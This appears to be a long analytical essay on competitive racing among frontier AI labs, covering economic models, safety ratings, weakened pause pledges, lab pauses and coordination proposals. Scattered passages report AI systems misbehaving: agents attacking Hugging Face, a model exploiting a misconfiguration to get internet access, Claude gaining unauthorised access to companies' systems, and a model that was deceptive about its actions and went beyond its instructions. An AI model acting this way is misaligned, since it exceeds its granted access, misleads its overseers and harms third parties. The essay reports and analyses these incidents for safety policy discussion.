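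Starting with AI capabilities too far ahead of safety research is a bigger problem. Under the same assumptions, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety research will catch up within about 2.3 years, and otherwise they race. A careful firm that pushes the frontier well beyond what safety research can handle may therefore leave both firms unwilling to stop, even though both would have kept pace with safety research if they had started level with it.

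The pacing strategy also fits the displacement argument poorly, because the leader gives up its whole lead, the follower catches up, and both stay in business. The lead is useful because, while it lasts, the leader controls the frontier and can stop there without another firm increasing the danger for a while.

### Hidden capabilities

In the game so far, each firm sees exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use models internally for months before releasing them. The game can include this delay if a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed lag.

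A firm can then break away without its rival noticing at first. If the rival takes *L* years to respond, the firm builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but neither can go faster than full speed, so the lead is permanent and the firm that broke away earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

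The effect of the lag depends on the hazard rate. With the numbers used above, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard rate is below 0.05. At 0.06, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than about eight months. At 0.10, it is still an equilibrium with a lag of four years, and at 0.15 or more it is an equilibrium at any lag. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when racing is only slightly worse for the firms than pacing, since a lag of several months could then determine whether pacing is an equilibrium.

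These figures probably understate the problem. In the game, a secret programme can go no faster than a public one, but a company whose hidden models do its research might keep speeding up. The game also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until release, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside a company could help, because rivals would learn about its progress sooner. A careful firm that wants others to slow down has a reason to let such evaluators in, although it would lose some of the surprise that helps it keep a lead.

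### Why each lab goes faster than the industry would choose

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much competition might speed up frontier AI development. It covers the takeoff period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out all three.

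The figures for racing are inputs to Gan's model, the figures under other rules are its outputs, and none of them are forecasts. Gan took the 18-month length of the period and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then chose how strongly the market rewards early arrival so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. If a common rule held all the labs to the research share that maximised their combined payoff, that share would be 0.06 percent, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

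The common rule is also very demanding. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

To see why the labs go so fast, consider one extra month of delay. Gan measures its benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A common rule accepts the month if it lowers *H* by more than the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25 percent. A racing lab accepts it only if the benefit is more than

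*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* is the reward for arriving early and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three labs this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

The *N* in *Nr* appears because each lab counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of the three labs' combined loss. The other term is the prize, which a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of a third. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this higher chance, since somebody wins the prize in any case.

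At the racing pace, one more month for all three labs would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent, but no lab would gain by taking that month alone. The labs go this fast because early arrival improves a lab's chance of the prize and because each lab ignores two thirds of the hazard from its own research. Either cause alone would produce a slower race. The chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent if early arrival gave no advantage, and 33 percent if each lab counted the full hazard. Each cause makes the other worse, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs only a third as much reward to justify going faster.

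Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect, because the labs respond by going faster. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise the share they spend on research from 50 to 75 percent, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent, or to 4.1 percent if a common rule also limited speed. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

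### One lab's restraint, more labs and open publication

When one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of that fall comes from the lab's own systems. The chance would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not slow down at all, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

A milder cut has less effect. If one lab reduces its research share to 10 percent, its rivals only reduce theirs from 50 to 46 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs made the same cut. A careful lab that slows down should not count on others following. How much it reduces the danger depends mainly on how much of that danger came from its own systems.

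Labs race harder when there are more of them. Each has a smaller share of the industry to lose, so it ignores more of the damage its speed could cause. It also has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. With two labs, each accepts a month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percent. This threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three labs and 10.6 percent with four.

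These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, labs may do a smaller share of research as their number grows. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk still rises because there are more labs. Removing a competitor therefore lowers risk under either assumption, which supports displacement if the careful firm drives the careless one out entirely.

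Gan also considers the case where every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, so working faster would not help it win the prize. Each lab's research would advance all the labs equally. If one of three labs did an extra unit of work, it would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much hazard. Each lab would then face the same trade-off between benefit and danger as under the common rule, so together they would choose the same slow pace.

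In practice, publication falls short of this. A lab that delays publication gets a head start, and any research it keeps private restores the incentive to race. Foreign rivals can also read what the labs publish. The developer of an open-weight model may release the trained parameters but keep the methods that produced them private. Publishing also gives dangerous capabilities to people who could not have developed them, whom the calculation leaves out.

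Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants a careful firm to win by keeping its methods secret. Secrecy protects a lead, and in this model the labs hurry mostly because they might gain one.

### Where the calibration fails

For some plausible inputs, no reward for early arrival, whatever its size, would make labs choose the 50 percent research share that Gan assumed. This happens, for example, when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the problem arises in part of the likely range.

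A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month that a lab spends at a dangerous level adds more hazard, and delay becomes less valuable. At half of computing power, a month's delay with an 18-month period reduces hazard by 10.8 percent through better safety knowledge and increases it by 2.6 percent through longer exposure. With a 9-month period, the reduction is 11.0 percent and the increase is 6.4 percent. If Gan keeps the original reward for early arrival instead of fitting a new one, the labs race even harder, at 95 percent of computing power.

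The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though these are for AI in general, not for a full-speed takeoff. At such levels labs would choose a speed above 50 percent even with no prize for coming first, because the risk is so low. This would not reassure critics of racing, but competition for the prize would no longer be the main explanation for the labs' speed. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe the fit works, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

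Whether labs slow down depends on how productive safety research is. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, labs would not slow down, either when racing or under a common rule. When safety research was half as productive as assumed, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs behave alike.

### Firms that differ in care

The September game and the three-lab model both leave out careless firms. In the game, both companies face the same safety threshold, so a leader can stop without harm while its rival catches up. If the rival knew less about safety, its systems might become dangerous before it caught up, and the leader's pause would give it time to reach that point. In the three-lab model, every lab adds the same hazard at the same speed, and it makes no difference who wins.

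In both models, customers cannot switch to a safer firm, and no firm goes out of business. A firm also cannot use a lead to do extra safety work, because safety advances at a fixed rate in the game and takes a fixed share of computing power in the three-lab model. The models can show how speed affects risk and how rivals respond to it, but not whether displacing a particular rival would help.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, addresses this question more directly. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

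If the firms have too little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With the paper's illustrative numbers and an average delay of two periods, this happens when each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race for ever. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most about 4 percent. Firms can stop with so little trust because the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in each period of racing.

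Two sensible firms can therefore race to disaster because each believes the other is reckless. The displacement argument starts from the belief that some rivals are reckless, and a firm that holds this belief too strongly will race against rivals that would have stopped. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped does not always prevent this. It encourages a firm to stop first, since its rival will soon respond, but it also reduces what the firm loses by continuing until it sees that its rival has stopped. At some levels of trust, somewhat faster news removes the equilibrium in which both stop together, and only much faster news makes stopping possible again.

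Winning may not make a firm stop much sooner either, if it still wants profit. In one example with perfect information, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a capability of 0.511, and competition can push the frontier no further than 0.588.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a difference in care, but between countries rather than firms. The follower starts six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. The calculation assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, which is about as much as displacement could achieve. Most of the risk remains because the more careful country is building the most capable systems at full speed.

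A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the total to 29 percent. The follower makes much of its progress by copying, which slows as the gap narrows, so it needs the full 12 months to catch up. But a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the total from 80 to 97 percent, because it holds the leader back late in the period and lets the less careful follower catch up when systems are most dangerous. Of the results from these models, this one best supports the fear that a careful developer's restraint could backfire.

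The results are much worse if the leader's success does not end the danger from the follower. The chance of catastrophe is then 99 percent if both countries race. It falls to 94 percent if either the leader pauses for 12 months or the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 62 percent if both happen. A careful leader in that position would have to slow down and also share its safety methods with the rival it had hoped to displace.

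## Do careful firms stay careful under competition?

The displacement argument depends on a firm being more careful than its rivals when it sets out to overtake them, and remaining so afterward. In 2026 independent reviewers rated Anthropic the most careful of the large AI developers, but only slightly ahead of OpenAI. By then both companies had safety rules that depended partly on what their rivals did.

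### What the safety ratings measure

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that called for a pause in the development of powerful AI in 2023, so it is not neutral about the industry, but it leaves the grading to a panel of six academics and the head of a youth campaign group. For the July 2026 edition, the panel considered 37 indicators for nine companies, using published documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

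| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

The earlier scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which used 35 indicators, so small changes mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 points.

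The gaps between companies' scores matter more to the displacement argument than their ranking. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI is 1.63 points ahead of xAI. If the scores are roughly right, a customer who leaves xAI for Anthropic reduces careless deployment much more than one who leaves OpenAI. But when Anthropic gained business customers in April 2026, OpenAI's share fell, and xAI's business grew quickly that autumn.

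The scores do not measure the ratio of harms on which the displacement argument depends. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, but that does not mean Grok causes four times as much harm per hour of use. The panel mostly judged policies, tests and disclosures. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, a category in which the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+. A company could raise its score in that category by publishing more, without making any model safer.

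The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it leaves out OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July and everything the companies did in response. Because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, readers can't tell whether the panel agreed that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or was split.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that these voluntary rules are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable. The companies with the most detailed promises have therefore also retreated from them, and their own documents show how.

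### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds at which a model needs safeguards. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

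The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause allowing the company to adjust the safeguards it requires for a capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

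A reasonable argument for this is that if attackers can already download an unprotected model that finds software flaws, blocking the same requests in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks but still inconveniences defenders. OpenAI also says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom.

"More protective than the other developer" can be a very low standard. It lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be, much as the player with the loosest restrictions sets the level for everyone in Polborn's 2025 model. The condition about overall risk should prevent a large drop in safeguards, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase. Ten successive adjustments that each raised the risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent.

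Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal team, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to announce publicly when it lowers its requirements, but not when the risk from a rival's models changes the group's judgement. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group.

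### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which is some of the best evidence for a race to the top.

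Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which training stopped at a threshold unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. The new version has industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular risk reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a dangerous model can lapse if a rival catches up.

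Anthropic's reason is a version of the displacement argument. In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, the company says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe. It says the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

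The strength of this reasoning depends on who would take Anthropic's place. If xAI did, a pause might well leave a much less careful company at the frontier. If OpenAI did, the ratings suggest that little care would be lost, and the world would gain whatever time the pause provided. In Gan's model of three equally dangerous labs, one lab's restraint lowers the risk considerably even if the others do not slow down at all.

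Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was right to say openly that it would not keep its promises, but that people had relied on them. He thinks breaking them will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. The promise was also never as firm as many people believed, because earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

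In a second post on the policy, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. Anthropic has done so often, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, goes further and says that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too harsh as a prediction about Anthropic, which has since delayed a model without being forced to. But outsiders could tell in advance from the old policy what would make Anthropic stop, whereas the new one leaves much more to the company's judgement at the moment when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

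Amodei defends the revisions as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may still add a firmer rule about speed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy on how quickly AI development should proceed, alongside the safeguards for particular models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are useful only if someone outside the company checks them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one such check, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

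The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

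This is a serious problem for a firm that wants to reduce risk by advancing faster. If its models are safe mainly because they are limited in capability, each advance makes them less safe unless the firm's alignment work improves quickly enough to compensate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

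METR had much more access for a second review, on the danger that AI might take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes to its policy. The update may have been an improvement, but Anthropic sets the threshold, decides when it has been crossed and can change it, so the company needs outsiders who are free to disagree.

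Anthropic is easier to criticise than most developers because it lets outside reviewers examine it. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that takes no part in such reviews has fewer published faults, whatever its practices are.

### Resignations

Some of the strongest criticism has come from employees. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post quoted by Harici, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

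Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He gave up money to leave, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. He could still be wrong about the risks, and a researcher who builds models may see less of the safety work than the people who do it. But he had worked at both companies, and he did not treat Anthropic as the careful exception.

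At least one person who stayed shared some of his concern. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, says Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. A careful company may well admit this more readily than a careless one, but the admission also means its care may not be enough.

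David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and later resigned. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that people needed to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. Mowshowitz points out that Robinson worries less about extinction than about ordinary failures, so his criticism does not depend on believing that superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture considerably better than OpenAI's, though still inadequate.

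Resignations are a biased sample, because satisfied employees seldom announce that they are staying. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar charge and also calls for caution, since a lawsuit presents one side. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth and speed before safety.

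### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI nevertheless gave up training time several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI also had early evidence that its new model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

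OpenAI's new precautions included monitoring far more of what its models did with tools, which added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The company said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This was more a response to another failure than a precaution, and it would not have been necessary if the first repairs had been good enough.

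On 28 September OpenAI also held back the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than its predecessor, but also more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. A company with no interest in safety might also have withheld a product that misled its customers.

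OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that it was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui also mentions the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI released its new flagship within about three weeks of announcing the August pause.

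### What Anthropic held back

The delay that hurt Anthropic most was probably that of its Mythos models. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company had models of this class in February but did not make them available outside Project Glasswing until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

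He also points to Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, which are strict enough to block some legitimate research. Biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, including those that operate through other countries. These restrictions cost it sales every day, whereas a pause is temporary. They also leave demand for other firms to meet.

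Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then searched about 481 million and found no others as serious.

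According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic later stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time. This reduces the chance of another accident, but Anthropic loses information more than revenue. With fewer of these tests, it knows less about how a model behaves online when customers start using it there.

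On 30 November Anthropic delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Pausing release delays the harm that customers might do with a model, but it need not slow research if the company keeps using the model internally.

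### Did rivals gain?

For over a month from late April, customers outside Glasswing could buy a model comparable to Mythos from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic still rose strongly between April and October. It might have risen faster without the delay, but the delay clearly did the company no serious commercial harm.

OpenAI's restraint briefly helped Anthropic. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought the cancelled release left Anthropic clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5. He suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. In November both companies released stronger models and were about level again, so OpenAI had trailed for perhaps two months.

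Not all the other rivals slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Meta was behind the leaders, so it needed more than two weeks to overtake them. Rivals gained most clearly from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, in which Anthropic lost classified work to companies that accepted the department's terms.

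These cases suggest that a leading company can hold back for weeks, and sometimes months, without losing its position. That weakens the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They provide less evidence about longer pauses or companies that are already losing customers.

### The selection problem

A careful firm can influence the frontier only while it can afford to stay there. It needs investors to pay for computing power, revenue to satisfy the investors, and good models to earn the revenue and attract staff. A firm that refuses too much work or delays too many models has less money for the next model, so competition selects for firms that compromise.

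Suppose ten careful and ten careless firms start at the frontier, and each year a careful firm has a 70 percent chance of staying there and a careless one a 90 percent chance. After five years, about 1.7 careful firms and 5.9 careless ones remain on average. The careful share falls from half to less than a quarter, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

So far, the three companies with the best safety ratings are also among the most capable, while some of the worst-rated are well behind. Rich companies can afford larger safety teams, which some customers and regulators expect. Competition has changed the leading firms' promises more than it has removed careful firms, since the top four in the index have all weakened their pledges to pause.

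Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks Anthropic's spending shows the effect of competitive pressure. He cites $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. Calvin also cites Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business that began before he called for pacing, and that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. He conceded that the company could have handled the remark about second place better.

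Both lists can be accurate. A company can give up large sums for safety each year and still spend far more on going faster, because otherwise it would not remain important enough for its safety sacrifices to matter. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which will give it more investors to satisfy.

The same pressure affects who works at the company. When the most worried employees resign, as Coxon did, those who remain are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. If the worried employees stay instead, they help to build the systems they fear and make it easier for the company to describe itself as careful.

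Any company can describe itself as careful. Jain says that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for safety, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind could make Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally just as well. If all three believe that a pause would put somebody worse in charge, none of them will pause for long.

A promise that outsiders could enforce would be more convincing evidence, but Anthropic gave up the closest thing it had to one in February. A company holding back for months while it was behind would also be more convincing, but there is still no clear case of this. Anthropic delayed Mythos while it was ahead, and OpenAI's two general pauses lasted two weeks or less. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, but it launched a new flagship model within weeks.

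## Can coordination replace the race?

The displacement argument depends on careless developers staying careless until somebody beats them, which is already untrue for some products. California took Cruise's robotaxis off the road in about three weeks, and X restricted Grok's image feature under pressure from regulators. Frontier developers are harder to restrain because their systems may do harm before they go on sale and some of their rivals are in other countries.

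### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards pacing frontier AI development, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. One is to place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, which he considers essential for checking any promise about speed. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for anyone else.

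He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what such limits might look like. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate might have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to build better AI.

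In the remaining, global step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping their export controls on chips. Amodei accepts that verifying compliance would be difficult.

In November he turned to legislation. Amodei named five principles for a law on frontier AI, and Lifland quotes much of the detail.

| Principle | What the law would require |
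|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model each time they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outside bodies test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives evaluators roughly the access of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
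| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

The government could also block a release, or stop a company from training or using a model internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The move from agreement to law matters because a law also binds companies that refuse to cooperate, as Amodei had pointed out in September. A careless American developer would have to slow down even if it were not losing customers to a better product. The displacement argument depends on the assumption that this cannot happen.

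Lifland supports the first three principles and, with misgivings, the power to block models. He expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is poor, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Instead of thresholds, he would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap is more practical because an inspector can measure computing power, whereas a company and its regulator could argue for months about whether safety had kept up. Lifland also wants a longer waiting period. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

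### Who has agreed to what

Three rivals backed the September essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" after an hour, Altman agreed soon after midday, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's support was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier appeals to slow down and his company had the lowest safety rating of any American developer in the July index.

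Berkowitz doubted whether the four men agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was an attempt to capture the regulators. It was a fair challenge. Both companies have since held back a model at some cost, but they also released stronger ones in November.

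The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from them all and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

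The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The Accord leaves open whether governments should later turn the commitments into law, and for now nobody can enforce them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

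The Accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Gan expects it to slow the race very little. It may also do little to build trust between rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, outside evaluators support pacing only if rivals learn from them, but under the Accord each company's auditors report to its own board.

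Self-policing has a mixed history. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success because it helped keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of safety. It cites the Boeing 737 Max as a failure because Boeing hid the plane's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do.

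An outside auditor should make faults harder to hide, provided the auditor is independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also objects that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and the connection did not stop it from publishing a harsh review of Anthropic's risk report. With a billion-dollar contract, Accenture would have more to lose by publishing such a review.

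### The antitrust obstacle

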